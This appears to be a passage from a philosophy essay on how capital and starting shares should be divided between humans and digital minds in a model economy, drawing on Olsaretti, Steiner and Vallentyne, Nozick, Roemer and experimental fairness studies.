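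Olsaretti rejects Parental Provision altogether, for two reasons. First, it would leave citizens with almost no duties of distributive justice to one another. Each person would have a claim against their own parents, and other people would step in only when the parents failed. People without children would not have to leave resources for later generations. In a society with digital minds, a human who created none could use up the world's scarce metals without owing the minds anything.

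Olsaretti's second reason is that most of what a society distributes comes from cooperation, which continues only because people keep having children. So when people without children complain that a larger population has reduced their share, they are often assuming a right to benefits that other people's children produce. Olsaretti thinks they should compare their situation with one in which they receive neither the benefits nor the costs of those children. By that standard, parents would rarely impose a net cost on anyone.

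In the model economy, if there were no minds, the 100 humans would have to work the 400 units of capital themselves and would get 2 each. With 10,000 minds, they get 10 each without working. They cannot reasonably claim the whole gain by right, because the minds' labour produces it. But an equal division would leave each human with 0.099, far less than the 2 they could have had alone, and a human who created no minds could fairly object to that. A tax that left every human with 2 would raise 800 and bring each mind's income to 0.18. Olsaretti does not consider this case, and the calculation assumes that the humans were entitled to their capital before the minds existed.

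Elford doubts that fairness alone supports charging parents. Luck egalitarians object when people are worse off through no choice of their own, which seems to describe people without children who must help pay for other people's children. But if they had the same opportunity to become parents, their position relative to parents is partly the result of their own choice. Elford compares this to a job for which Abi and Isobel have an equal chance to apply. Isobel worsens Abi's prospects by applying, but does not treat her unfairly. So anyone who wants parents to bear the full cost needs a separate argument about which costs people may impose on others.

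This reply is much less helpful to the creators of digital minds. Most people can have a child, but few own a data centre that could run 1,000 minds. Elford also points out that sharing the cost of children does not give parents more resources for their own lives, since it only adds new people with claims. A firm that rents machines to digital minds does gain resources, because it earns more rent whenever another mind needs a machine.

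Even if everybody should contribute, it is unclear how much. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, observes that political theorists have concentrated on who should share the costs of children and neglected how much each should pay. One reasonable starting point is how widely people already share the benefits. Olsaretti suggests that a society that pays everyone a pension out of the next generation's work may also have to share the cost of raising that generation. Similarly, a government that taxed digital minds' wages to support retired humans would find it hard to justify making creators solely responsible for those minds' starting shares.

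### Firms, minds that copy themselves, and creators who cannot pay

A firm that makes minds for profit is the easiest kind of creator to hold liable for a new mind's starting share, because it acts deliberately and gains from the result. But in the model economy with 10,000 minds, even a firm that owned all the capital would lose money by creating another mind if it had to supply the share. The new mind would add about 0.05 to the total income from capital, while an equal share of capital would pay that mind about 0.099. Self-ownership already discourages creation by denying creators a mind's wages, as the section on the welfare theorems explained, and liability would discourage it further.

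But several parties may have helped to create the mind. Vallentyne counts as parents whoever is ultimately responsible for bringing the child into existence, who may include a fertility clinic's staff and need not include the biological parents. He believes much the same holds for any being with moral standing, including one made in a laboratory. Bostrom and Shulman count both an AI's original developer and whoever starts an instance of it as its creators, but they are discussing a duty to consider its welfare, not a duty to give it property. If both owed it a starting share, a customer who started a mind to sort some invoices might owe it a large sum. It would be more practical to charge the developer, which could include the cost in its price.

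Vallentyne's view would count a mind as a parent if it copied itself but not if a thief copied it, since he holds that people cloned against their will have no special duties to the clone. Under Steiner and Vallentyne's rule, a mind that had received a full share would have to give all of it to its first copy. A mind that had never received anything would have nothing to give, so others would have to provide the copy's share. It would be unfair to blame that mind much. Olsaretti asks what parents should contribute only on the assumption that they are not already victims of another injustice, and a mind that never got its own share may well be such a victim.

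A new mind keeps its claim even if its creator is bankrupt or dead. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that everyone who already exists must then provide the share, but only if nobody can make the creator do it. Defenders of Parental Provision can accept this as a last resort that is unjust to the people who provide the share but avoids a worse injustice to the child. If all the creators in the model economy were bankrupt, everyone would again share the 400 units equally, much as if the minds had appeared by themselves.

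Creators could bring this about on purpose. A firm might set up a subsidiary with no assets, have it create the minds and then close it. A wealthy individual could give everything away. Steiner and Vallentyne deny that the dead have any right to leave property to chosen heirs, so whatever a creator still owned at death would join the common pool. But they allow people to make gifts during life that take effect at death, which would work almost like a will. A law meant to enforce creators' liability would have to put the minds' claims ahead of such gifts.

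### Bonds and quotas

It would be safer to collect the money before the mind exists. If digital minds reproduce quickly, an equal basic income would soon fall below what a human needs. Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest that creators might have to post a bond large enough to meet the needs of the minds they create, or that governments might issue a limited number of permits. Bostrom and Shulman add that any universal safety net would need limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas for humans alone the problem would arise only in the very long run.

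To judge whether such limits are fair, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Some people would make enormous numbers of children they could not support, and any welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Societies would probably restrict the practice. If those restrictions would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds that can actually reproduce that fast.

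John Stuart Mill came close to this view about ordinary families. In *On Liberty*, as Olsaretti quotes it, he wrote that having many children in an overcrowded country is "a serious offence against all who live by the remuneration of their labour", because the children will compete for work. He thought a state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family. The first 100 minds in the model economy could make the same complaint, because their wages fall by nine-tenths as others arrive.

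The test is persuasive, but it supports only rules that treat similar powers alike. A law that stopped digital minds from copying themselves but let human-owned firms keep producing them by the thousand would fail it. People in the garden debris case would also be restricting themselves, whereas a human legislature would be restricting digital minds, who might have no vote.

A bond protects a mind from destitution but gives it no property, so it guarantees much less than an equal start. At the rate of return in the economy with 10,000 minds, 0.04 units of capital would cover one mind's running costs indefinitely, so bonds for all 10,000 would require the entire 400 units. But the creators would keep the income from the bonds for as long as the minds could support themselves, and since each mind earns exactly enough to run, the minds might never receive anything.

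A quota of 2,500 minds would make the minds better off without a tax, because the wage would stay at 0.2. But each human would receive 5 instead of 10, and total output would be only half as large. The permits would also be valuable to owners of capital, so if a government gave them to the firms that already dominated the industry, it would create another unearned endowment. Selling them and dividing the proceeds among the new minds seems to fit the purpose better.

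### Whether copies have one claim or many

In all these figures, each digital mind counts as a separate claimant, but that is less obviously right when the minds are exact copies. Shulman and Bostrom say it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. If all 10,000 minds were copies of one original and together counted as one claimant, there would be only 101 equal shares. Each human would have an income of 9.9, and each copy about 0.101. The humans would keep nearly everything they had before, and could say they had divided the capital equally.

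That result is a good reason not to count copies as one. A firm could avoid almost all its liability by producing one design in bulk instead of several. Bostrom and Shulman also think that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. If so, switching off one of two suffering copies would halve the suffering, and it would be strange to deny the second copy a claim to relief.

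On the other hand, if every copy counts as a full claimant, a mind can multiply its share at will by copying itself. The answer may depend on what the share is for. Every running copy needs electricity, so claims based on need should probably go by the number of copies. Claims to property or political power are different, because a mind could make copies solely to collect more of them, leaving less for others. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might hold some rights and responsibilities jointly, such as those involving intellectual property or a shared reputation. They point out that two such instances can be more alike than the same person is at two distant points in life.

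Shulman and Bostrom propose that someone who makes duplicates of themselves might have to share their vote with them. The same rule could be extended to capital. If a mind chose to make 100 copies of itself, all 101 minds would split its existing share. If a firm made the copies, the original would keep its share and the firm would owe each copy a share of its own. Nobody could then gain shares by copying themselves, and no firm could save money by making many minds from one design.

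This would leave voluntary copies much poorer than other minds, which conflicts with Steiner and Vallentyne's principle that a newcomer has the same claim however it came to exist. But unlike other newcomers, an exact copy remembers deciding to make the copies and knowing what they would get, which seems to weaken its complaint, at least on the first day. After ten years of different work and friends, the copies would be separate people by most standards, and it would be harder to justify treating them as one person who had divided a single share among too many copies.

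### Shares for groups instead of individuals

A society could give humans and digital minds one fixed share per group, regardless of how many members each group has. Rawls took this approach to relations between countries. In his example, which Olsaretti describes, two peoples start with equal resources and equal populations. One supports women's employment, has small families and becomes richer. The other has generous parental leave, large families and a fast-growing population, and ends up poorer. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the first people compensate the second for the results of its own policy.

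The example would apply to digital minds if they decided as a group how many of them there should be. But in the model economy, human firms may create the minds, and humans could hardly tell the minds to live with the consequences of a decision humans had made. Steiner and Vallentyne reject group shares even between generations. If a generation of 10 comes before a generation of 20, Gosseries tentatively lets the first use half of all natural resources. Steiner and Vallentyne allow it only a third, because they think justice holds between individuals, and the first generation has 10 of the 30.

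The table shows what incomes would be under several divisions of the capital, first with 10,000 minds and then with 40,000, if each group divided its share equally among its members.

| Division of capital | Each human (10,000 minds) | Each mind (10,000 minds) | Each human (40,000 minds) | Each mind (40,000 minds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans own everything | 10 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Equal share per head | 0.099 | 0.199 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
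| Half to each group | 5 | 0.15 | 10 | 0.075 |
| 10% to humans | 1 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.095 |
| 0.01% to humans | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

If shares are equal per head, everyone's income halves when the number of minds quadruples. If humans and minds instead each hold any fixed share as a group, the minds' incomes halve but the humans' incomes double, because the humans' capital earns more rent. So group shares would protect humans' incomes when minds outnumber them, but would also give humans a reason to keep creating minds.

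Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion of 99.99% for super-beneficiaries and 0.01% for humans would be very bad for humans in this economy, where they make up 1% of the population and would get a hundredth of an equal share. Total income from capital would have to grow to 10,000 times its size for 0.01% of it to match what humans received when they owned all the capital. Shulman and Bostrom assume astronomical wealth, and that much growth may be possible in such a world. In a poorer world, humans would have little reason to accept the split.

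Their reasons for the split are mostly reasons to compromise: guarding against moral error, respecting people's different values, bargaining considerations and political realism. They say that preserving human property could be defensible as a wise practical compromise, whether or not fundamental moral theory would favour it. They compare it to supporting minorities that are expensive to maintain, and give the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family as examples. None of this implies that humans' rightful share is 0.01%, or that the minds have a right to the rest.

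The 10% figure is closer to a claim about what humans ought to have. Bostrom and Shulman offer three possible minimum levels, and say that the case for each is plausible but weaker than for the one before. The first is a fantastically good life for everybody. The second is at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe for each person, which for eight billion people would be 0.0008% of the total. The third is that existing humanity should control a significant fraction of natural resources and wealth, for example 10%. They make all their proposals very tentatively and do not derive the 10% from any principle, so it is better treated as a starting point for negotiation than as a measure of what justice requires.

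They do specify that humans should hold the 10% in a broad distribution, and for most humans the distribution could matter more than the percentage. If capital in the model economy follows the actual distribution of wealth, each of the poorest 50 humans receives 0.4 when there are 10,000 minds. An equal share per head would cut that to 0.099, while dividing a 10% share equally among humans would raise it to 1. But if the 10% followed today's distribution of wealth, each would get only 0.04.

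## Whether consent makes the terms of work just

The dispute over starting shares would matter less if a digital mind's agreement could make its pay just. Digital minds in the model economy choose whether to work. Each compares the going wage with the alternative, which is to stop running, and takes the job. If people who freely accept an offer have no complaint about its terms, then perhaps a wage of 0.1 is just no matter how humans came to own the capital.

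### Voluntary choices among bad options

Nozick holds that a choice can be voluntary even when every alternative is much worse. Whether it is voluntary depends on what has limited the alternatives. Someone may voluntarily walk to a place they would rather fly to unaided, because only nature stops them from flying. When other people have limited the alternatives, the choice is still voluntary if those people had a right to act as they did.

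Nozick illustrates this with 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry, where each sex agrees on how to rank the members of the other. The most desirable pair marry first, which removes the first choices of the next pair, and so on. The last two can only marry each other or stay single, and each would have preferred any of the 25 others. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because everyone ahead of them was entitled to choose somebody else.

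He treats a worker who must work or starve in the same way. A digital mind needs electricity because of physics, and humans who refuse to supply it for free are only keeping what is theirs. So the mind accepts its wage voluntarily, provided that humans really do own the power stations and processors.

Suppose two economies have the same machines, the same wage and minds with exactly the same thoughts, but in one of them the owners' ancestors stole the land. On Nozick's account, the minds in that economy may not be working voluntarily, even though those in the other are, because the people who limited their options had no right to. Finding out whether a mind consented therefore requires knowing how the owners' ancestors got the land. The mind's acceptance also can't show that humans hold their capital justly, because it counts as voluntary only if they do.

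This is consistent with Nozick's theory, in which titles come from just acquisition and consent only transfers them, as when fans paid Wilt Chamberlain. But it means that anyone who defends the wage by pointing to the contract first has to defend the owners' titles to the capital.

G. A. Cohen thinks Nozick's definition of being forced is wrong. In an essay in *Analytical Marxism* (Roemer 1986), he points out that it implies a rightly imprisoned criminal is not forced to be in prison, which is absurd. Cohen says that people are forced to do something when they have no reasonable or acceptable alternative. By this definition, a digital mind that would otherwise stop running is forced to take some job, whoever owns the processors.

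Cohen concedes that many workers have an alternative. For example, some immigrants arrived in Britain with nothing, saved painfully and bought a shop. But he compares workers to ten people locked in a room with one key, where only one person can leave. Each is free to take the key and go if nobody else is trying to leave. Yet nine must stay whatever happens, so Cohen calls the group collectively unfree.

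The first 100 minds in the model economy could be in this position. Each works with four units of capital and can save most of its wage. If humans were willing to sell 20 units, any of the minds could save enough to buy the four it works with, but at most five could do so, and the other 95 or more would have to go on working with other people's machines. The 10,000 minds are worse off still, because none of them can save anything to buy capital with.

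Nozick asks why workers who dislike their employers don't pool their savings and start their own firms. One reason he gives is that many people prefer a fixed wage to the risks of ownership. When Ford's Edsel car failed, the workers who had built it did not have to return part of their pay. A cautious digital mind might well choose wages for this protection, but it has that choice only if it earns more than its running costs.

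The philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues that libertarian defences of the market depend on a definition of voluntariness that already contains moral judgements about rights (Olsaretti 1998, *Freedom, Force and Choice*). On her definition, a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it because they believe they have no acceptable alternative. She judges acceptability by an objective standard of well-being (*The Concept of Voluntariness*), so an option that leaves basic needs unmet would presumably be unacceptable.

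By this definition, most minds would work non-voluntarily at a wage of 1 as well as at 0.1, since their alternative to working is the same. An unconditional payment of 0.1 would let every mind refuse work and keep running. With 100 minds, this would cost a tenth of the humans' income. With 10,000, it would cost 1,000, all of the humans' income, so making every mind's choice voluntary could be very expensive.

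Libertarians may not have to accept such a payment even if they accept Olsaretti's definition. In *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, Bornschein (2022) argues that taxes also force people to do things, and that letting someone starve, however reprehensible, does not interfere with them. The definition would instead require courts to stop enforcing contracts that people signed out of desperation. That could hurt the poor, because nobody would lend to them. A processor owner who could not enforce a rental agreement would demand payment in advance, which a new mind could not make.

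The warning about contracts is a good one, but the objection to taxes, like Nozick's, depends on the owners being entitled to their capital.

One of Olsaretti's examples, which Bornschein quotes, seems especially relevant to digital minds. A guide finds a traveller lost in the desert and will lead them out only if they sign a contract to work for the guide for ten years at subsistence wages. The guide did not cause the danger, but Olsaretti thinks the offer is unjust because the guide chose terms that the traveller could not refuse. A processor owner who makes the same offer to a mind facing shutdown has less excuse if they also created that mind.

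### What would happen if the minds left

A worker could accept a job fully voluntarily and its terms could still be unjust. Roemer (1992), in *Second Thoughts on Property Relations and Exploitation*, imagines that Andrea has a big machine and Bob a small one, and that this inequality is unjust. Bob could support himself on his own machine, but Andrea offers him a job that provides the same living for less work. Bob gladly accepts, and Andrea lives off the profits. Roemer thinks that Andrea exploits Bob even though nobody forced him to take the job, but that she would not be exploiting him if the machines had been justly divided.

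Exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them. Marx thought that capitalists exploit workers by keeping part of what the workers' labour produces. Nozick objects that, on Marx's definition, exploitation also occurs wherever working people support those who can't work. *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (Roemer 1985) proposes defining exploitation instead as the result of an unjust distribution of productive assets.

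To test whether a group is exploited, Roemer asks what would happen if it left the economy and produced on its own. The group is exploited if three things are true: it would be better off leaving with its per-head share of society's capital, everyone else would be worse off with the rest, and everyone else would also be worse off if the group left with only what it owns.

In the model economy with 100 minds and 100 humans, the per-head share of capital is two units. If the minds left with their 200 units, they would produce √(200 × 100), or about 141, which is 1.41 each instead of their present wage of 1. The humans would produce nothing, because nobody would work the other 200 units. They would also produce nothing if the minds left with no capital. By this test, the humans exploit the minds, even though everyone in this economy has the same income.

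Humans who could work as well as the minds would still lose, though less badly. They would each have to work half the time to earn the income of 1 that they now receive without working.

Roemer also describes a weaker test, in which the group leaves with only its own property. He calls exploitation by this test feudal, because serfs who left with their family plots would no longer have to work for a lord. The minds own nothing, so they would produce nothing if they left, and by this test they are not exploited. Roemer explains that no group in a competitive equilibrium is exploited in this sense, because none could do better by withdrawing and trading among its own members. He thinks that economists who deny that workers are exploited usually have this test in mind, and that by this test they are right.

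The table applies these tests and two others to the economy with 100 minds. It assumes, as before, that 100 of the 400 units of capital are unimproved land.

| What the minds take with them | Capital | Labour | Output per mind | Better off than with a wage of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what they own | 0 | 100 | 0 | No |
| An equal share of the land | 50 | 100 | 0.71 | No |
| An equal share of all capital | 200 | 100 | 1.41 | Yes |
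| An equal share of all capital and of everyone's ability to work | 200 | 50 | 1 | No |

The last row uses Roemer's test for socialist exploitation, which treats skills as shared too. By this test the humans do not exploit the minds, but only because it gives the humans half of the minds' capacity to work, which contradicts the assumption that the minds own themselves.

Whether humans exploit the minds under this test therefore depends on how much capital the minds have a right to take, which the test does not settle. The minds could match their present wage with 100 units, a quarter of the capital, whether there are 100 minds or 10,000. So anyone who thinks they are entitled to more than that should conclude that humans exploit them, while anyone who thinks they are entitled only to their labour should conclude that humans do not.

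The test can also miss an injustice. If the minds had a right to an equal share of the land and stayed in the economy, each would receive 0.125 in rent on top of its wage. By that standard, humans are keeping rent that belongs to the minds. Yet the test finds no exploitation, because the minds would be worse off if they left with their share of the land and lost access to the humans' machines.

A defender of the owners could reply that the minds would manage badly on their own. Roemer accepts that this could matter, since some capitalists contribute scarce skills as well as property. If leaving made the minds about 30% less productive, that loss would cancel their gain from taking a share of the capital, and the test would no longer count them as exploited. But the humans in the model economy contribute only property and no skills.

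Roemer's test can also wrongly classify people with no property or power as exploiters. Suppose the minds owned all the capital and each gave up 0.7 of its income of 2 to support humans who could not work. Each mind would keep 1.3, less than the 1.41 it could have by leaving with an equal share of capital. The humans would starve without the minds, so all three of Roemer's conditions would hold and the humans would count as exploiters.

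Roemer saw this problem in the case of invalids, old people and children. He considered adding a condition that the exploiters must dominate the exploited, but admitted that this was ad hoc because he had no definition of domination. Veneziani (2008), in *Exploitation, inequality, and power*, argues that some notion of power or dominance is essential to exploitation. That seems right here, because humans have power over digital minds when they own every processor the minds run on, but not when they depend on the minds' support.

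### Whether a trade that helps both sides can be wrong

Each contract between a mind and its employer makes both better off than they would be without it. If the owner of an idle processor may leave it idle, it is hard to see how renting it to a mind on harsh terms could be morally worse. Philosophers call this argument the nonworseness claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), the claim is that dealing with someone cannot be morally worse than refusing to deal with them if one has a right to refuse, both sides consent and benefit, and nobody else is harmed.

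The philosopher Alan Wertheimer formulated the nonworseness claim but rejected it. Matt Zwolinski has defended it, mainly in debates about sweatshops and about sellers who raise prices after disasters. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, quotes Zwolinski's argument that it seems unfair to burden employers with extra duties when they already do more than morality requires. Most people do nothing for sweatshop workers and are rarely blamed for it.

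Faraci replies that the argument does not separate how good an outcome is from whether somebody acted wrongly in bringing it about. The employer could have offered a fair wage, but outsiders could not. So an employer may act wrongly by paying too little, even though outsiders would also be wrong to cause the employer to withdraw the job.

In the economy with 10,000 minds, a human with four units of capital employs 100 minds, pays each of them 0.1 and keeps 10. That human could pay each mind 0.15 and still keep 5. But a legal minimum wage of 0.15 would put about 5,600 minds out of work, as we saw earlier. On Faraci's view, someone could consistently condemn the low wage and oppose the minimum wage.

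Zwolinski also argues, with the economist Benjamin Powell, that workers can waive any extra obligations an employer might have. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* goes further, arguing that consent is morally valid in many standard cases of exploitation and that, if valid consent makes an act permissible, these cases are not wrong. This may be true of the contract itself, but a mind that signs one agrees only to work at the going wage. It was never asked whether humans should own all the capital, and it had no power to refuse that arrangement.

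The conditions of the nonworseness claim may also fail for digital minds. A creator who has made a mind dependent on a particular machine may no longer have a right to refuse to deal with that mind. Hiring newcomers lowers the wages of minds that already exist. Economists don't usually count a change in prices as a harm to third parties, but lower wages could cause minds close to subsistence to stop running.

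A fair wage is hard to define, partly because dividing the gains from a bargain equally can mean charging a desperate person more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the hiker values survival at a million dollars, the hiker gets 99.9% of the gains, so an equal division would require a higher price. Similarly, a mind that values its life highly may gain far more from a wage of 0.1 than its employer does.

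Wertheimer's own standard is the price that a competitive market would set if nobody took special advantage of anyone's ignorance or desperation. John Locke similarly thought a merchant could charge even a high market price for an anchor, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress fifty times as much. By Wertheimer's standard, the wage of 0.1 is fair because every employer pays it. But he allows that a price can be unjust even if it isn't exploitative, and a competitive price reflects who owned what beforehand.

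Perhaps no individual employer exploits a mind in the model economy. The last of the 10,000 minds adds about 0.1 to its employer's output and is paid 0.1, so the employer gains almost nothing from hiring it. The humans as a group still receive 1,000, though only the minds work. If this is unfair, the unfairness comes from how capital is distributed, and replacing greedy employers with decent ones would not correct it.

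### Minds built to agree

So far we have assumed that minds want to be paid more, but a creator could build minds that want very little or that enjoy serving. Under Olsaretti's definition, people work voluntarily if they would take the same job even if they had acceptable alternatives. A mind that loves processing invoices might therefore work voluntarily for 0.1, even though it would stop running if it refused.

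Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But they do not think consent reliably protects even an AI as capable as a human adult, because its creator may have engineered it to consent. They also warn that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until the copies formed an enormous exploited underclass.

Copying can produce a workforce that agrees to low wages without anyone altering a mind's desires. Suppose 99 of the first 100 minds refuse to work for less than 0.5, but one will work for 0.1. If that one keeps copying itself as long as a copy can earn its running costs, the wage will fall to 0.1 and the other 99 will have no work. All 10,000 workers will then be copies of the one willing mind, and all will have agreed to the wage. We could infer very little from their agreement about whether the wage was fair,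 because it would be unanimous only as a result of the copying.

Some philosophers think a contented worker has no grounds for complaint. In *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007), Steve Petersen defends building robots that want to serve people, even if the robots matter morally. Nobody chooses their first desires, and humans get theirs from genes and upbringing. A creator who makes a mind that loves processing invoices overrides no earlier wish, such as a wish to paint, because the mind did not exist before. If the mind enjoys its life and would choose it again, it is hard to say how it has been harmed. Bostrom and Shulman partly agree, in that they do not think it is generally wrong to design AIs with specific motivations.

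Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020) that an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than those its designers chose. They especially worry that people will be tempted to build AIs that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators' benefit.

Their proposal allows a mind to love its work but not to think that its own interests don't matter. This distinction seems important for pay. Many nurses love nursing, and some would do it for much less, but few people think that this makes a lower wage fair. A mind could likewise enjoy its work and still object that the owner receives a hundred times as much for doing nothing. If it never objects because its creator removed its capacity to see itself as having claims, the lack of objection is poor evidence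 that it has none.

Humans also come to want less when they have less. Philosophers call these reduced desires adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen argued that very poor or oppressed people may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is a bad measure of how well they are doing. Few people would conclude that an exhausted landless labourer loses any claim to land by giving up hope of it.

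The comparison with digital minds is imperfect. The fox wanted the grapes before it found it couldn't reach them, and a labourer who received land might soon want to keep it, so their contentment came from deprivation and would probably disappear with it. A mind designed to want nothing has not adapted to anything, and its desires might stay the same however much it received. Its situation seems closer to that of a child raised by parents who profit from its obedience than to that of someone resigned to having little.

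One way to try to tell engineered contentment from genuine contentment is to give one copy of a digital mind some capital, explain its options and see whether it goes back to its old job. This would expose a mind that was merely resigned or ignorant, but a mind whose preference had been thoroughly designed would pass. Shulman and Bostrom discuss stricter accounts of well-being, in which a preference counts only if its holder also wants to have it, or if it comes with suitable feelings and behaviour. They expect that designers could build minds that meet these requirements too.

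If examining the mind can't settle the matter, it makes more sense to regulate the creator. Bostrom and Shulman propose that AIs able to judge their own creation should be likely to approve of it. They don't consider approval sufficient, because they also propose that people try not to create an AI that would probably lead a miserable life, even if it approved.

Their rule protects a mind's welfare but does not settle its pay, since a happy mind may still receive less than its share. Among humans, a person who wants little is still entitled to an inheritance, and can give it away. The same principle could apply to digital minds, whatever starting share they are due. But creators could design a mind to give its share back to them, so the law might have to keep the share in trust and forbid gifts to the creators, at least until the mind had spent some years among people who did not profit from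 its generosity.

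## What experiments show about judgements of unequal starts

Philosophers often support a theory of justice by describing a case and relying on readers to share their reaction. Nozick expects readers to agree that Wilt Chamberlain may keep his ticket money, and Satz expects them to condemn a slave economy however efficient it is. Economists have tested such reactions by asking people to divide real money. Their experiments involve only human workers, so any application of the results to digital minds is an inference.

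### Three ideals of a fair split

In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Hole and colleagues gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each (about $50 at the time). They randomly assigned each student a rate of return that would either double or quadruple whatever the student invested. The students chose how much to invest, learned what a partner had invested and earned, and proposed how to split the pair's total income.

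Suppose one student invests 200 kroner at the high rate and the other invests 100 at the low rate. They produce 800 and 200, for a total of 1,000. A strict egalitarian would give each 500. A libertarian, as the study uses the word, would give each what they produced. A liberal egalitarian would ignore the rates, which nobody chose, and divide the money in proportion to the investments, giving about 667 to the first student and 333 to the second.

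Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. With so few students, the margins of error are too wide to tell which of the first two groups was larger. The students were dividing money between themselves and another person, and on average offered that person only 27%, so an offer did not directly show what a student thought was fair. The researchers instead inferred this using a statistical model of how offers changed with investments and rates of return.

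The liberal egalitarian ideal is close to luck egalitarianism, since it holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. Despite its name, the libertarian ideal that people are entitled to whatever they produce is closer to John Bates Clark's position than to Nozick's. For Nozick, entitlements would depend on what the rules had promised, and the students in this experiment knew from the start that someone would divide the income afterwards.

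In the model economy with 10,000 minds, strict equality would give everyone about 0.2, while paying each side its marginal product would give each human 10 and each mind 0.1. If working is the only choice anybody makes, the liberal egalitarian ideal would give each mind 0.2 and the idle humans nothing. Humans who had saved to build their machines could count that saving as an investment, but heirs could not. The liberal egalitarian ideal may seem like a compromise between the other two, but it is the harshest of the three ideals on humans who inherited their capital.

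### Luck and performance in the United States and Norway

Researchers study what people think is fair by asking impartial spectators, who have no money of their own at stake, to decide what two strangers will be paid. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,000 spectators in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. The samples largely matched the adult population in age, gender and region, though educated people were overrepresented.

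Each spectator decided the pay of a real pair of online workers. One worker had provisionally received $6 and the other nothing, and the spectator could move money between them. In the first version, a lottery had picked the worker who got the $6. In the second, the more productive worker got it. The third version used a lottery again, but the lucky worker lost two dollars for every dollar the other received.

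| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally after a lottery | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally when the more productive worker got the money | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Split equally after a lottery, when sharing was costly | 58.1% | 76.0% |
| Estimated share of meritocrats | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Estimated share of libertarians | 29.4% | 13.8% |

Here, meritocrats accept inequality that comes from performance but not from luck, while libertarians accept both. Each spectator saw only one version, so the researchers could not identify any individual as a meritocrat and instead estimated the share of meritocrats by comparing the groups. They counted everybody who split the money equally in the second version as an egalitarian, so the second row also gives the share of egalitarians in each country.

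The lottery version is closest to the question of starting endowments, because neither worker did anything to deserve the $6. Most spectators in both countries split it equally between the workers. This seems to count against Nozick's claim that unequal holdings need no special justification, at least as a description of what people think. But Nozick allowed that a government may have to justify treating people unequally, and these spectators were more like a government than like the customer in his example, who chooses between two cinemas.

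The libertarian share has a similar weakness. The workers knew that a third person might redistribute the money, so none of them had a secure claim to it. Almås and colleagues agree that the experiment's libertarians are people who find the existing distribution fair, and they think this comes close to the libertarian position on redistribution. The share may also include people who simply prefer not to interfere.

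A meritocrat is also not necessarily a luck egalitarian. Spectators learned which worker had been more productive, but not whether the reason was effort or talent. A luck egalitarian would want to know, since talent is mostly unchosen. Someone who rewards productivity whatever its source might be just as willing to reward a digital mind for abilities its creator gave it, and rewarding those abilities could eventually leave most humans far behind.

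In the third version, an equal split left each worker with $2, so a third of the money disappeared, yet 58.1% of the Americans chose it. This loss had no clear effect in either country on how much inequality spectators accepted. The reduction in output that some economists fear from redistribution therefore seems to have mattered little to these spectators. But only two dollars were lost. If a similar proportion disappeared from an economy where digital minds could barely pay for their electricity, some of them would stop running, and spectators might well choose differently.

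### Less agreement across sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The source of an inequality again mattered much more than the cost of reducing it. In a 2020 draft of the study, changing the source from luck to performance increased the inequality people accepted by about five times as much as making redistribution costly did.

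Countries differed mainly over whether inequality due to luck is fair. Averaged over the three versions, Norwegians chose the least inequality and Chinese participants the most (Science Norway, *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*). Most people in China and India opposed redistributing what others had gained by chance, according to a press release on the study (AlphaGalileo, *Luck or merit?*). *Attitudes to inequality*, an earlier review (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), reports that meritocrats are fairly rare in both countries and in many poorer ones, and suggests that the focus on merit may be a Western phenomenon.

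The review defines libertarians as people who accept any inequality if the procedure was fair. Their view is similar to what Rawls called the system of natural liberty. A fair lottery satisfies them, and the model economy might too, since nobody in it breaks the rules. So luck egalitarians cannot say that everybody shares their starting point, which seems to be a minority view in the world's two most populous countries.

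People who share a principle can also disagree about the facts. A meritocrat who thinks the rich worked for their money will accept a gap that another meritocrat rejects as the result of luck. The 60-country study found that people generally believe luck explains more of inequality than merit does. This suggests that many meritocrats would be open to taxing existing fortunes, but we can infer little from it about how they would regard a fortune that somebody had built by making the first digital minds.

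These views begin early and can change. In a follow-up study that Science Norway describes, adults divided rewards between children. Chinese five-year-olds accepted inequality due to luck almost as readily as Chinese adults, while Norwegian children hardly accepted it at all. Almås and colleagues review Norwegian work in which most fifth-graders were egalitarians but most children from the seventh grade upwards were meritocrats. In an American trial, children randomly assigned to preschool were more egalitarian than the control group more than two years after the programme. Adults who lost a laboratory tournament later gave more to other losers.

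### When a bad start discourages effort

The lottery and productivity versions kept luck and performance separate. That is harder to do in real life, because people with poor prospects often have less reason to try. For *Shallow Meritocracy*, Andre (2023) ran a series of experiments with about 9,000 Americans in total to test whether spectators make allowance for this.

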